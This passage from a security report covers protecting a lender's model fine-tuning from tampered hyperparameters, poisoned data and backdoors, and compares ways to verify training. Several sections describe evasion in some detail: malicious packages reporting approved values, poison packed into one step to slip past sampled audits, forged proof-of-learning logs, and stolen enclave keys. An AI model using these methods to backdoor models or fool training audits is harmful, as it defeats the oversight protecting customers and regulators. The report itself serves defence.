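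Next, the program builds the optimiser. PyTorch divides the weights into groups that can have different settings, and fills in a default for any option that a group leaves out. If an upgrade changed that default, it would change the recipe without anyone editing the file. *Plumbline* (Wen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that Amazon uses to check whether training runs do what they should. The system found 61 faults, all accidental as far as the paper reports, and 27 of them were in software that a training framework depends on, not in the framework's own code.

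A job that stops partway resumes from a checkpoint, which usually stores the optimiser's settings along with the weights. In a forum thread, *Optimizer lr changing after loading state dict*, a PyTorch user set the learning rate to 0.01, loaded a saved optimiser and found that the rate had changed to 0.05, because loading is meant to restore the earlier settings. Someone who can write to the lender's checkpoint folder may therefore be able to change the learning rate without touching the configuration. Conversely, PyTorch's *torch.optim.Optimizer.load_state_dict* warns that a program can overwrite the loaded rates if it creates its scheduler, which varies the rate during training, after loading the saved optimiser.

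Once training starts, code inside the job can change a hyperparameter in memory, or change only the weight updates calculated from it, without altering any file.

### Review, approval and allowed ranges

The lender should treat its configuration file like program code. Each setting gets its own line, even if it matches the default, with a note explaining the value. Anyone who wants to change a setting submits a proposal showing the old and new values, and a second person must approve it. The UK National Cyber Security Centre's *Machine learning principles* recommends two-person controls where necessary. OpenSSF suggests Allstar, a tool that enforces code review rules on repositories.

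Whoever approves a hyperparameter change has to understand what the setting does. A machine learning engineer can judge a new batch size, but a cut in privacy noise should go to whoever is responsible for customers' privacy. If the author edits the proposal after approval, the approval should lapse.

Even a good reviewer can't always tell from the file whether a learning rate is safe. A program can at least enforce limits that the lender has tested. With invented values, they might look like this:

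```
learning_rate (peak)    0.00001 to 0.00005
privacy_noise           at least 20
messages_per_payee      at most 20
source_weight           0.5 to 2
shuffle                 on
```

These limits would stop the accomplice from raising the chat window's weight from 1 to 100. At the highest permitted weight, 2, the criminal's 12 messages would make up 0.012% of training draws instead of 0.006%.

Limits on individual settings can miss some tampering, though. OpenSSF's change from 50/50 to 70/30 needs only the allowed weights of 1.4 and 0.6. The lender should also calculate each source's share of the training draws and limit that. Privacy noise has the same problem. If the accomplice leaves the noise at 20 but raises the number of full-dataset steps from 100 to 400, ε rises from about 2.8 to about 5.8, the same increase as halving the noise would cause. A limit on ε catches both changes.

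Strict limits would hinder researchers, who need to try unusual values. The lender can apply the limits only to runs whose model might be released, and keep experiments on separate machines. NCSC warns that starting development in a less secure research environment can introduce vulnerabilities that are hard to remove later, so the release run should start from reviewed files instead of continuing from an experimental model.

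The file of limits needs its own approvers. Otherwise the accomplice could lower the minimum noise first and the noise itself a week later.

### Signing the resolved configuration

A signature on the repository file shows whether anyone has edited it since approval, but it doesn't cover an option added at launch. For that, the lender has to sign the resolved configuration, the complete list of settings after the program has combined the file, the overrides and any defaults it knows about. The process could go like this:

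1. The launch program writes every setting to one list. It adds the digests of the dataset manifest, package lock, training code, base model and any checkpoint, plus a new run number.
2. It puts the list into a standard form, with the settings in alphabetical order and every number written the same way. Otherwise 0.00002 and 2e-5, which are the same number, would produce different hashes.
3. The approver looks at what has changed since the last approved list and signs the new list's hash.
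4. On the training machine, the job builds the list again from the options it actually received. If the hash or signature doesn't match, the job stops.

The last step catches overrides that someone adds after approval. The run number prevents anyone from reusing last year's settings, whose signature is still valid, provided the job accepts each number only once.

The list can include only the settings available to the launch program. A default inside a library may not appear on it, and a checkpoint can replace a value after the job has compared the hashes.

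### Reading the values back

To close these gaps, the job can read the running optimiser's settings and compare them with the signed list. The forum user did something similar by printing the learning rate before and after loading the checkpoint. A single check before loading would have shown 0.01 and passed, so the lender's job should read the settings after everything has loaded, just before the first step, and again at intervals. It should read the settings for every group of weights, whereas the forum user printed the learning rate for only the first. Any option missing from the signed list should count as a mismatch, so that the check catches new defaults.

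The learning rate usually changes during a run, so the job has to compare it with the value planned for each step. Suppose the lender's rate climbs to 0.00002 over the first 100 steps, then falls steadily to zero at step 2,000. At step 1,050 it should be 0.00001. If the job resumes there but the scheduler starts counting from zero, the rate climbs again to 0.00002 over the next 100 steps, when it should have fallen to about 0.000009. The peak rate is still within the permitted range, so only a comparison with the schedule would find the mistake.

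Five of the faults that Wen and colleagues found involved resuming from a checkpoint, and none of them raised an error. In one, the optimiser's step count was lost. The resumed run's loss then differed from an uninterrupted run's by up to 3.7%, whereas repeated uninterrupted runs differed from each other by at most 0.02%. Plumbline detects such faults by comparing the restored state with the saved state bit by bit.

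Reading back a hyperparameter's value doesn't prove that training uses it. In one of Wen and colleagues' examples, the learning rate was 0.000005, but 92% of the sampled weights that should have changed in a step stayed the same, even though the loss looked normal. The program stored weights in a low-precision format in which a weight of 0.02 can change only in increments of about 0.00012, so most of the tiny changes were rounded away.

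A stronger check works out the setting from its effect on the weights. In the first section's example, gradient descent moved a weight from 0 to 0.6 when the slope was −6, so the rate must have been

η = (0 − 0.6) / (−6) = 0.1

Optimisers such as AdamW need a longer calculation that includes their running averages and weight decay. Plumbline recalculates the full update at higher precision and compares it with the update the optimiser made.

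Three of Wen and colleagues' design rules would also suit a security check. The expected value must not come from the code under test. A check that can't finish reports an inconclusive result, never a pass. Where a tolerance might hide a fault, the system plants that fault in a copy of the input, and the check passes only if it detects the planted fault. But Wen and colleagues built Plumbline to find mistakes, and they didn't test it against malicious software written to evade the checks by reporting the approved values whenever the job queries them.

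### Logs, launch rights and isolation

At every launch, the lender should record the signed list, the values read back and who started the job in an append-only log, where programs can add entries but can't alter or delete them. If each entry includes the hash of the previous one, a change to an old entry can be detected because the hashes no longer match. Someone could still recompute all the hashes or remove the latest entries, so the lender should regularly copy the newest hash to a system that the training team can't write to. The log won't stop a bad run, but the lender can use it to identify which models to retrain. OWASP also recommends monitoring for suspicious changes, such as those made outside office hours.

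The people who edit the settings for a release run shouldn't be able to launch it. The launch account should accept only the ID number of a signed list of settings, with no free-text options, so that nobody can override the settings at launch. An insider working with an attacker would then need a colleague's help or password. A team of three may find this too cumbersome for everyday experiments but can still do it for releases. Similarly, the automated search program can propose settings but shouldn't be able to approve them.

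RAND recommends isolating the training environment and giving each account only the access it needs. For the lender, this means a release run has no internet connection, allows no interactive logins and uses only the packages in the lock file. Some processors can also hide a run from the machine's administrators and attest to which code is running, as the next section explains.

Isolation keeps out new code but does not remove a malicious package that has already been approved. To detect what that package does, the lender would need to make the comparison with independent software that Rahaman and colleagues suggest.

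Rounding differences make it difficult to check a training step by comparing its gradients with those from a trusted implementation. Wen and colleagues use such a check, and fail a step if the difference is more than four times the measured noise. The largest difference for a step without a known fault was 3.44 times the noise, and the smallest for a step that failed because of a known fault was 4.35 times. Because these values are so close, an attacker who made a small enough change would probably pass the check.

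OWASP also suggests training several models in separately protected environments and ignoring any whose output deviates from the rest. This is more expensive, but an attacker would have to compromise most of the environments. If all the runs use the same altered configuration, however, their outputs will match and the comparison won't reveal the tampering.

### What alarms on loss and gradients catch

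Training programs usually plot the loss and the size of the gradient, and can raise an alarm if either is abnormal. RAND recommends monitoring the loss for signs of poisoning and backdoors.

This works well against a learning rate high enough to make training diverge. In the earlier example with a loss of 5w² and a learning rate of 0.21, each step multiplies the loss by 1.21, so an alarm set to trigger when the loss doubles would go off after four steps. The size of the gradient grows by 10% a step, so an alarm on it would also catch the problem early.

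Lowering the privacy noise, by contrast, reduces the loss. In the same model with a learning rate of 0.01, adding random noise with a standard deviation of 20 to the slope at every step keeps the weight from settling at zero, and the loss averages about 1.05 in the long run. With a standard deviation of 10, the average is about 0.26. An alarm triggered by rising loss would therefore not go off as the model's privacy protection weakened. The difference in loss would be smaller in a real model, where much of the loss comes from messages that are hard to classify. The lender could also set an alarm for unusually low loss, but loss can be low for many innocent reasons.

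An alarm on gradient size misses the change too if the program measures the gradient before adding the noise. A better test measures the noise directly. Suppose the program caps the size of each message's gradient at 1 and adds noise with a standard deviation of 20 to the total for each weight. A separate program takes a random sample of 10,000 weights, subtracts each total before the noise from the total after it, and calculates the standard deviation of the differences. This should nearly always be within about 0.4 of 20. If someone has halved the noise, it will be close to 10, so the test can detect the change in a single step. The lender should keep only the standard deviation, because anyone who obtained the gradients without noise could use them to reconstruct customers' messages.

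Accidental faults give more evidence of what alarms miss. *TTrace* (2025), a paper on finding errors in training software, warns that runs with silent bugs may have loss and gradient curves similar to a correct run's. Of the 61 faults in Wen and colleagues' study, 32 were silent: training continued and the loss kept falling. Only one of the 32 was first found by checks on whole runs, and at least 16 of the 32 were in runs that passed those checks.

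In one case, a loading error scrambled part of a model, so its loss started at 17.08 instead of 1.48. The loss still fell, so the run passed. An alarm that compared the starting loss with an earlier run's would have caught this, and the lender can easily add one. RAND's advice works better for detecting sabotage than for detecting backdoors, which may barely change how a model handles ordinary inputs.

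### Four ways to halve the privacy noise

Suppose the lender has approved privacy noise of 20, and somebody wants the model to train with 10. They could edit the repository file or add an override at launch. If the file leaves the setting out, a library upgrade could lower the default from 20 to 10. A malicious package could also halve the noise in memory as the program adds it, leaving the stored setting at 20.

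| Control | Repository edit | Override at launch | Changed default | Change in memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Review and second approval | Yes, if the approver understands the change | No | Only if someone reviews the upgrade closely | No |
| Allowed range (at least 20) | Yes | Yes, if the check comes after overrides | Only if the default is on the list | No |
| Signed repository file | Yes | No | No | No |
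| Signed resolved configuration | Yes | Yes, if the job rebuilds the list | Only if the default is on the list | No |
| Read-back against the signed list | Yes | Yes | Yes | No, because the setting still reads 20 |
| Append-only log | Leaves evidence | Leaves evidence | Leaves evidence if it includes read-back values | No |
| Separate rights to edit and launch | The editor needs someone else to launch | Yes, if launchers can't add options | No | No |
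| Isolated training environment | No | No | Blocks unapproved upgrades | Blocks unapproved code, but not an approved package |
| Alarm on rising loss | No | No | No | No |
| Noise measured by separate software | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, if the package can't alter the measurements |

Read-back detects the edit, the override and the changed default, provided the signed list has the right value. If a careless approver signs a list with the wrong value, 10, the job will enforce 10. Review and range checks are therefore still necessary, even though they cover fewer of the routes for tampering.

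The lender has to keep out the package that makes the change in memory, or measure its effects from outside. The noise test covers only the noise, so software that alters weight updates needs a different test, and the lender can't write one for every possible change. It makes sense to start with a full list of settings, a second approval, range checks and read-back, which a small team can set up with ordinary scripts. The lender can then add outside measurement for the few settings that protect customers, starting with privacy noise.

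### Trackers, logs and contracts

The controls so far protect the settings from being changed. Keeping them confidential depends more on who can log in to the experiment tracker.

Several serious flaws in MLflow, a widely used open-source experiment tracker, were disclosed in 2026. *CVE-2026-2652 Detail*, published in May by the US National Vulnerability Database, reports that versions up to 3.9.0 could leave parts of the server open even when password protection was on. An outsider could submit jobs, read their results, cancel running jobs and insert false records into experiments. Version 3.10.0 fixed this. *CVE-2026-0545* (2026), a notice from Spain's national cybersecurity institute, INCIBE, describes the same unprotected job functions and adds that an outsider might be able to run code on the server if it allowed jobs to run and at least one permitted job could perform powerful actions.

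MLflow's password file also contained a fixed default login. Anyone who knew it could run code with an administrator's rights, according to Zero Day Initiative's *MLflow Use of Default Password Authentication Bypass Vulnerability* (2026). OSV's *CVE-2026-2635* (2026) rates the flaw's severity at 7.3 out of 10. The maintainers received the report in October 2025, and Zero Day Initiative published its advisory in February 2026. The advisory now lists 3.16.1 as the fixed version, so upgrading to 3.10.0 to protect the job functions would not have removed the default login.

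A break-in to an MLflow server could expose much more than settings. CrowdSec, a security company, notes that the server holds credentials for file storage and a database, and often for the machines that train and serve models. In CrowdSec's data, 34% of the organisations that attackers targeted were small offices. The company takes this as a sign that many MLflow servers are machines someone set up for a single project. The figure doesn't show how many attacks succeeded.

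If the lender uses MLflow, it should install a patched version, replace the default password and make the server reachable only from its own network. It should turn off job execution if nobody needs it, and limit what the server's stored credentials can access. Release runs also shouldn't take their settings directly from MLflow, since an intruder could have altered its records.

In its training logs, the program can print the run number instead of the whole configuration, and authorised staff can use that number to look up the settings. The lender should list what else the program may print, because a list of forbidden items will miss settings added later.

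A hash alone doesn't hide the settings, because they are as easy to guess as a short message. The lists of plausible values in Rahaman and colleagues' experiments allowed only 7,104 recipes, and a computer can hash them all in well under a second. If the lender wants to publish the digest of its signed list, it should add a secret random number to the list before hashing it, as it does for messages.

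Access should expire automatically. A contractor's account can end on the same day as the contract, and an engineer's access to an old project can lapse unless a manager renews it. The lender also has to revoke access tokens, because a script may still be able to use them after the owner's account closes.

Suppliers that tune models or host training need to see some of the settings. NCSC advises organisations to hold suppliers to the same standards they apply to other software. The lender's contracts could specify who owns the settings, whether the supplier may reuse them for other clients, when it must delete them and how quickly it must report a breach. A consultant may still remember a setting such as the learning rate, but a contract can give the lender a legal claim if the consultant uses it for a competitor.

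### Should recipes be secret?

NCSC argues for secrecy because attackers often begin by gathering information. If the lender announces which open model it fine-tuned, a criminal can download that model and use it to develop attacks that may also work on the lender's version. NCSC recommends reviewing marketing material, privacy policies, academic papers and open-source contributions before publication, and briefing the non-technical staff who release them. OWASP adds that configurations are typically critical intellectual property, and OpenSSF argues that training scripts could be worth more than the trained model.

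Publishing a recipe lets other people reproduce the work and find mistakes in it. Plumbline depends on public information because it tests whole runs against a published recipe and individual layers against a public implementation of the model. Wen and colleagues could not give a verdict on the layers of DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash because it had no implementation on Hugging Face in the versions they tested. NCSC also accepts that sharing information can benefit everyone who uses machine learning, and that many details are already public because of the field's academic roots.

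The two sides disagree less if the lender considers each setting separately. Publishing an ordinary learning rate or batch size would give a criminal little help and probably do the lender little harm. The payee cap and the source weights would help a criminal plan an attack, so the lender has good reason to hide them. It shouldn't depend on hiding them, though, because any engineer who has worked on the model may remember them. The case for publishing is strongest for ε, which customers can use to judge how well training protects their messages. A developer that has spent millions finding its training recipe has more to lose than the lender and may reasonably publish less.

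Neither publishing the settings nor keeping them secret protects them from tampering. If the lender publishes a noise level of 20 but trains with 10, outsiders will review settings that it didn't use, and customers will get less privacy than it promised. If the settings are secret, the same change reduces customers' privacy just as much, and only the lender's own checks can detect it.

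## Can anyone prove that a model was trained as declared?

Suppose the lender announces that it trained its model on 200,000 customer messages with privacy noise of 20. A customer or regulator has only the lender's word for it. The signed lists and logs in the last section help the lender check its own staff, but the lender controls the machines that produce them and could falsify them. The lender would have the same problem if it paid a cloud company to do the fine-tuning, because the company could add its own data, skip half the steps to save money or plant a backdoor. A signature or build attestation would show who made the claim about the training, but not whether it was true.

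Researchers have tried four ways to get better evidence. An auditor can repeat parts of the training run and accept a close match, or repeat the run so precisely that the weights come out identical. Whoever runs the training can also supply a mathematical proof, or use hardware that signs a statement about what it ran.

### Why honest runs have different hashes

Repeating the training and comparing hashes usually fails as a check, because rounding can make a sum depend on the order of addition. Suppose a computer keeps three significant digits, and three messages contribute 100, 0.4 and 0.4 to the total slope for one weight. If it adds 0.4 to 100, it gets 100.4, which rounds to 100, and adding the other 0.4 gives 100 again. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 0.8, and then 100.8, which rounds to 101. With a starting weight of 5 and a learning rate of 0.01, the new weight is 4.00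 in the first case and 3.99 in the second, so the hashes differ.

Neither computer made a mistake, but the two weight files have unrelated hashes, and nobody can tell from the hashes how close the files are.

Real computers keep more digits but still have this problem. In *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism*, Srivastava, Arora and Boneh (2024) trained the same models on three types of Nvidia graphics processor, with the same software and random seed and the settings for repeatable results switched on. Each type produced different weights, although repeated runs on one type matched.

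That exception could help the lender, whose fine-tuning run is small. An auditor could rent the same type of processor, install the same software, repeat the whole run and compare hashes. The methods below are for runs too large to repeat in full, auditors with different hardware, and trainers who can't show an auditor their data.

### Repeating parts of the run

Jia, Yaghini and colleagues (2021), in *Proof-of-Learning*, accept small differences between runs instead of trying to remove them. They mainly wanted to settle disputes over who owns a model, since a thief who copies the finished weights doesn't have the intermediate ones. Their protocol works like this:

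1. The trainer saves the weights every k steps. It also records the hyperparameters, which examples went into each batch, and a hash of those examples.
2. The auditor checks the starting weights. If they were supposed to be random, they have to pass a statistical test. If they came from another model, that model needs a proof of its own.
3. The auditor loads a checkpoint, trains for k steps with the recorded data and settings, and measures how far the result is from the trainer's next checkpoint. It passes if the distance is below a threshold.
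4. To save time, the auditor repeats only the few largest updates in each epoch, on the theory that a forger has to make a big jump somewhere.

Both the threshold and the shortcut turned out to be weak. A threshold loose enough to allow ordinary rounding differences can also let forged updates pass, and *"Adversarial Examples" for Proof-of-Learning* (2021) proposed attacks that exploit this. Fang, Jia and colleagues (2022), in *Proof-of-Learning is Currently More Broken Than You Think*, could not get one of these attacks to work and found that an auditor could block another by requiring more frequent checkpoints. But the team, which included Proof-of-Learning's inventors, then developed attacks that needed less computation and worked across different settings of the protocol. One of them exploits the shortcut. A forger who knows that the auditor will repeat only the largest updates can make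 those valid and fake the rest.

Fang and colleagues found that a threshold adjusted to the size of each update stopped every attack known at the time. They couldn't prove that it would stop future ones, because a proof depends on unsolved questions about how gradient descent behaves in large networks.

The tolerance also makes it harder to tell which data a model learned from. *Can Membership Inferencing be Refuted?* (2023) describes replacing the examples named in a log with different ones that produce almost the same updates. In principle, a developer could use the altered log to deny having trained on a particular customer's message.

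Later protocols check training while it is still running. In *PoTS* (2025), the auditor trains a copy of the model alongside the trainer's and compares the two at the same steps, to catch a backdoor as early as possible. To decide how much difference to allow between them, the auditor trains several times with different randomness and measures how much the results vary.

Liu and Sharma (2026), in *Training Witnesses*, have the trainer's machine record fingerprints of the weights, the optimiser's state and the data at every step, in a chain of hashes. The system then repeats about 1% of the steps, chosen at random. In tests on language models with 100 million to 2 billion weights, this made training take up to 1.19 times as long in the main multi-processor tests. If k steps are dishonest, the chance of repeating at least one of them is

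1 − 0.99^k

or 92% for 250 dishonest steps, but only 1% for a single one. Liu and Sharma report that the system detects any meaningful amount of poisoning almost every time, but they spread the tampering evenly through the run. The 250 documents in Souly and colleagues' experiment came to about 420,000 tokens, and one step of a large run can process over 4 million. An attacker could therefore put all of them into one step, which a 1% check would nearly always miss. The backdoor might not survive, since Souly and colleagues' fine-tuning attacks worked best when the poison was spread out.

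The practical version of the system also relies on a deliberately scrambled program that runs on the trainer's computer. Liu and Sharma assume that the trainer can't modify the program undetected or forge its output, which is a strong assumption because the trainer has full control of the machine.

### Repeating the run exactly

To make the hashes match, Srivastava and colleagues remove the rounding differences. The trainer calculates with 64-bit numbers and rounds to 32 bits after each layer of the network. This usually erases tiny differences between two machines, just as 2.7131 and 2.7132 both round to 2.71. But 2.7149 and 2.7151 round to 2.71 and 2.72. When a result might be this close to a rounding boundary, the trainer records which way it rounded, and the auditor copies that choice if necessary.

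The trainer and the auditor each hash their checkpoints into a Merkle tree. If the two roots match, so do all the checkpoints. If the roots differ, a search through the tree finds the first checkpoint that differs, and a judge repeats only the short stretch of training before it. An auditor can't just allege cheating, and a trainer who refuses to take part fails the audit.

The method gave identical weights on every pairing of the three processor types, for both an image classifier with 23 million weights and the language model GPT-2 with 117 million. Training took 1.2 to 1.4 times as long as usual, and the audit 1.3 to 1.7 times. For GPT-2, the rounding log took about 20 megabytes a step, compared with 2.78 gigabytes for storing the weights at every step, as Proof-of-Learning would. The auditor needed only about 20 of the recorded choices per step. A dishonest trainer could falsify some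 of these choices, but could only choose among models that differ by a few roundings, which is probably not enough to plant a particular backdoor.

Newer systems fix the order of the additions, so they don't need a rounding log. *Verde* (2025) introduces RepOps, a library whose operations give the same result on different hardware. It added around 60% to the running time of a Llama model with a billion weights. Verde also compares at least two trainers' runs of the same job, which at least doubles the total computation.

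The largest demonstration of exact replay comes from Gensyn, the company that makes RepOps. In *OPEN-1B*, Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues (2026) trained a language model with 1.61 billion weights on 400 billion tokens, using 48 graphics processors for about a month. Anyone can replay a step of this run on a home computer and get exactly the same bits. For this, they also had to derive every random number from the seed and a fixed position, and keep the data in the same order regardless of how many processors shared the work. They published the dataset, the code, a hash for every step and a checkpoint every hundred steps.

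Reproducibility made training about five times as expensive as with optimised PyTorch. Partly for that reason, Gensyn used only a tenth as much text as the developers of a comparable open model, and its model scores lower on standard tests. One home computer can't replay the whole run, so Donaghy and colleagues want many volunteers to share the 80,957 steps. The run is verified only as far as volunteers replay it. Auditors use the same RepOps library as the trainer, so a replay would reproduce any hidden flaw in the library and the hashes would still match.

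Exact replay is better suited to a public model trained on public text than to the lender's model, because the lender's auditor would have to read customers' messages. Privacy noise makes replay even less suitable for the lender, because the auditor would need the random numbers used to generate the noise and could use them to subtract the noise.

### Proving the calculation without showing the data

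A zero-knowledge proof lets a trainer convince others that a calculation is correct without revealing the private numbers in it. The trainer first publishes a commitment to its data and weights, in effect a hash made with a secret random number, so that it can't change them later. Software then turns every multiplication and addition in the training into an equation and combines the equations into polynomials, which the auditor tests at random points.

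A small example shows why a random test is enough. Suppose someone claims that (x + 1)(x + 2) equals x² + 4x + 2. The correct answer is x² + 3x + 2, which matches the claimed one only when x is 0. If the auditor picks x at random from a billion whole numbers and calculates both sides, they will miss the error only one time in a billion. Real proofs use the same principle to check huge numbers of equations at once, and they mask the values they reveal so that nobody can work out the data.

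Auditors can check these proofs quickly, but producing them is slow. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), a survey, explains that training is much harder to prove than a single answer from a finished model, because a run is long, often random, and carries its state from one step to the next. Early systems managed only very small models:

- *Enabling Verifiable Output Lineage for Virtualized ML Workload Execution* (2026) cites overheads of 518 to 4,200 times the training time for logistic regression, one of the simplest kinds of model.
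- *zkDL* (2023) presented itself as the first zero-knowledge proof for deep learning training. Liu and Sharma give its speed as under a second per update for 10 million weights.
- Kaizen, from 2024, was tested on a different type of network, an image classifier with 10 million weights. Each training step took 22 minutes to prove according to Srivastava and colleagues, or about 15 according to a later paper. The proof was only 1.36 megabytes.

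Fine-tuning is easier to prove if only a small adapter changes. In *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025), each step took 16.8 seconds to prove with a small adapter and 31.2 seconds with one twice the size. Proving 10,000 steps with the smaller adapter would take about 47 hours, which a company like the lender could manage. The final proof was 4.1 megabytes, and a laptop could check it in less than a fifth of a second.

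*zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) covers the largest models in this research, but it proves a finished model's test score rather than how the model was trained. The trainer commits to the model before the auditor reveals the test questions, then proves the score. Proving took 41 to 59 seconds for models with 1.1 to 1.5 billion weights and 131 seconds for one with 13 billion, though these times come from benchmarks of the main operations rather than one complete proof. A model trained on different data with a different recipe could get the same score.

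Even so, a proof of this kind might be more useful to the lender's regulator than a proof of training. The regulator could choose company names for the name-swap test after the lender had committed to its model, and learn the result without seeing the weights. However, the proof uses a copy of the model with its weights rounded to whole-number steps, so the lender would also have to show that the model it serves behaves the same way as the copy.

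A narrower proof would be enough for the lender's claim about privacy noise. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026) describes proofs that training capped each example's gradient and added the declared noise at every step. Liang and colleagues report that related proofs can take around 100 hours even for CIFAR-10, the small set of photographs.

Zero-knowledge proofs hide the data and the model but not the training procedure, because the public checking program essentially contains it, according to *A Framework for Cryptographic Verifiability of End-to-End AI Pipelines* (2025). A developer using these proofs might therefore have to reveal some of its training procedure.

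### Hardware that signs what it ran

In confidential computing, a processor runs a program in a protected area that the machine's operator can't read or alter. Such an area is called a trusted execution environment, or enclave. The processor can also produce evidence of what it is running, in a process called remote attestation, which *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) describes:

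1. When the protected area starts, the processor hashes the code and configuration loaded into it. The result is called a measurement.
2. The auditor sends a fresh random number, so that nobody can reuse an old report.
3. The processor signs the measurement and the number with a key that its manufacturer vouches for.
4. The auditor checks the signature and compares the measurement with the one expected for the approved program.

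To cover a training run, the program inside also hashes the dataset, the configuration and the finished weights, and includes these digests in the signed report. Laminator did this in enclaves on Intel processors. *PAL\*M* (2026) extends this to large generative models, using Intel's newer TDX, which protects a whole virtual machine. *Atlas* (2025) proposes a framework for recording provenance throughout a model's life, and suggests that the framework could incorporate Laminator's reports. *EnclaveX* (2026) combines protected processors with protected graphics processors for training and fine-tuning.

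Older graphics processors have no such protection, and *Towards TEE-Certified DP* (2026) describes training a large model entirely in an enclave on an ordinary processor as often impractical. It proposes keeping the weights, the optimiser and the noise generator in the enclave and sending the gradient calculations to an unprotected graphics processor. The enclave recalculates a random sample of the results. This would suit the lender well, since an auditor could confirm that the program added the noise without seeing the random numbers.

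However, a measurement covers only what was loaded at the start. *Enabling Verifiable Output Lineage for Virtualized ML Workload Execution* warns that this kind of attestation misses attacks that change the program's behaviour while it runs. If the lender's approved software includes a malicious package that halves the noise in memory, the processor will still correctly attest that it loaded the approved software.

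Researchers have also broken the hardware. Schneier on Security's *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (2025) explains that enclaves are meant to separate the company that runs a chip from the company that secures it. In October 2025, researchers published TEE.fail, an attack that requires physical access to the server. They placed a device between the processor and its memory, using off-the-shelf parts that cost less than $1,000, according to SecurityWeek. The chips' memory encryption is deterministic, so the same data can produce the same scrambled text each time, and the researchers used these repetitions to extract secret keys.

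The Hacker News (2025) reported that these included attestation keys from fully updated Intel and AMD machines. Anyone with such a key can sign a false report. The researchers also showed that an attacker could use stolen keys to run AI work without protection while passing Nvidia's attestation check. TEE.fail works on DDR5 memory, whereas WireTap and Battering RAM, two attacks disclosed a few weeks earlier, had worked only on the older DDR4.

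Intel and AMD both published advisories, but SC Media reported that neither intended to issue mitigations. How much this matters depends on who owns the machine. If the lender rents a protected machine from a large cloud company, a criminal would need to get a device into the data centre. But if a regulator checks a developer that trains on its own machines, the people with physical access work for that developer. They might need to break only one machine, because they could use its key to sign reports about training done elsewhere.

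### The four approaches compared

| Approach | What it proves | What the auditor has to trust | Extra cost | Largest model shown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Partial re-running | The repeated steps match the declared data and settings, within a tolerance | The threshold and the choice of steps; for Liu and Sharma's system, also a program on the trainer's machine | Up to 1.19 times the training time (2026) | 2 billion weights |
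| Exact re-running | The repeated steps give identical weights | The replay software, and at least one honest auditor who can see the data | 1.2 to 1.4 times the training time plus a full audit (2024); about 5 times the training cost (2026) | 1.61 billion weights |
| Zero-knowledge proof | The declared calculation links the committed data and weights | The cryptography and the proof software | 17 to 31 seconds a step for an adapter (2025); 15 to 22 minutes a step for a small image classifier (2024) | About 10 million weights when all of them change; 13 billion for a test score only |
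| Confidential computing | A particular program started, and reported particular data, settings and weights | The chip maker, the secrecy of its keys, anyone with physical access, and the program itself | Moderate on suitable hardware; often impractical without protected graphics processors | Large generative models |

None of the first three methods has been shown to work for an entire training run at the scale of the leading commercial models. Confidential computing is the most likely to reach that scale soon, because it doesn't require repeating the run or proving every calculation, but it also depends most on trusting a manufacturer.

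### A faithful run of a bad recipe

A perfect proof that the lender trained its model exactly as declared would still hold if the criminal had tampered with the data and settings before they were declared. The declared dataset may contain the criminal's 12 questions about Alder Supplies and the bribed annotator's labels. If a careless reviewer approved the source weight of 100, it is part of the declared recipe.

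Donaghy and colleagues acknowledge that an audit doesn't remove a model's biases, but say it does show an auditor which biases may be present. An audit rules out undisclosed data, so investigators know that whatever went wrong came from the published dataset or recipe, though they still have to find it.

Random numbers are a less obvious gap. In Goldwasser and colleagues' example, the outside firm tampered only with the random numbers, so an auditor who repeats the run with those same numbers will get the same backdoor and a matching hash. Deriving all the numbers from one seed helps, but a dishonest trainer could still try many seeds and keep the one it likes best. The lender could prevent this by supplying part of the seed after the trainer has committed to the data and recipe.

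A fine-tuned model also inherits whatever was in its base model. Jia and colleagues require a separate proof for the starting weights and for any model those weights came from. The base model the lender downloaded came with no such proof, so even flawless evidence about the fine-tuning wouldn't rule out a backdoor in the base model.

Some proofs could also help outsiders examine the recipe and data. The *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* survey describes ZkAudit, in which a developer proves that its committed data produced its committed weights, and auditors can later request other calculations on the data or the weights. A regulator could ask for the largest number of training messages that name the same company, and so confirm the lender's payee cap without reading any messages. But the regulator would first have to know that a criminal might flood the dataset with one company's name.

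## What do official guidance and law ask for, and does it fit the attacks?

A large customer or an auditor may ask the lender whether it follows recognised guidance on AI security. Governments and research bodies have published plenty of guidance, nearly all of it voluntary. The advice on data, threat modelling and outside components is largely consistent across documents, but they usually cover hyperparameters in only a phrase and sometimes omit them.

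### Britain's principles, guidelines and code

NCSC's *Principles for the security of machine learning* (2022, revised 2024) is the oldest of the main documents. Its principles are non-binding and are meant for anyone who develops, deploys or runs a system with a machine learning component. NCSC recommends version control for data, so that a team can return to a known good dataset, and vetting annotators in proportion to the harm that wrong labels could do. If a team can't vet its annotators, it can split the dataset so that none of them sees all of it. For threat modelling, NCSC advises teams to work out what happens to the wider system when the model fails, and to refine the answer during development. It also recommends getting models and other components from trusted sources, with a bill of materials.

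The principles contain nothing about protecting hyperparameters. NCSC suggests recording a model's training data, creator, intended scope and hash, among other details, but not its training recipe. Its advice on configuration settings concerns how much of a model's output each kind of user can see. The principles also "do not specifically cover reinforcement learning", so the drift penalty is outside their scope. NCSC's reason is that developers build reinforcement learning systems differently, and it says such work probably needs further security measures.

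In November 2023, NCSC and the US agency CISA published *Guidelines for secure AI system development* with partners in other countries. They are also voluntary, and are for providers of AI systems, including companies that build on someone else's model. Under the guidelines, providers should document their data sources, model the threats to their systems and check their suppliers. The guidelines do include hyperparameters among the design choices that a provider should make with its threat model in mind.

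The UK government's *Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI* (2025) is more specific. It uses "shall" for requirements and "should" for recommendations, although the whole code is voluntary. The lender both adapts and runs a model, so it has the duties of a "Developer" and a "System Operator". It has to document the source of public training data, and should record the web address and collection time so it can later check whether a reported poisoning attack reached its dataset. Its threat model has to cover security risks from outside components, and the lender has to re-run evaluations on any released model it intends to use.

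Two provisions in the code apply to hyperparameters without naming them. Provision 3.1.1 requires threat modelling for any risks that arise "when a new setting or configuration option is implemented or updated". It is more sensible to read this as asking the lender to assess each setting once, fix a permitted range, and repeat the assessment when somebody wants to go outside it, although the literal wording could mean a fresh review for every trial in a hyperparameter search. Provision 8.3 recommends an "audit log of changes to system prompts or other model configuration", which would record the accomplice's edit but wouldn't stop it.

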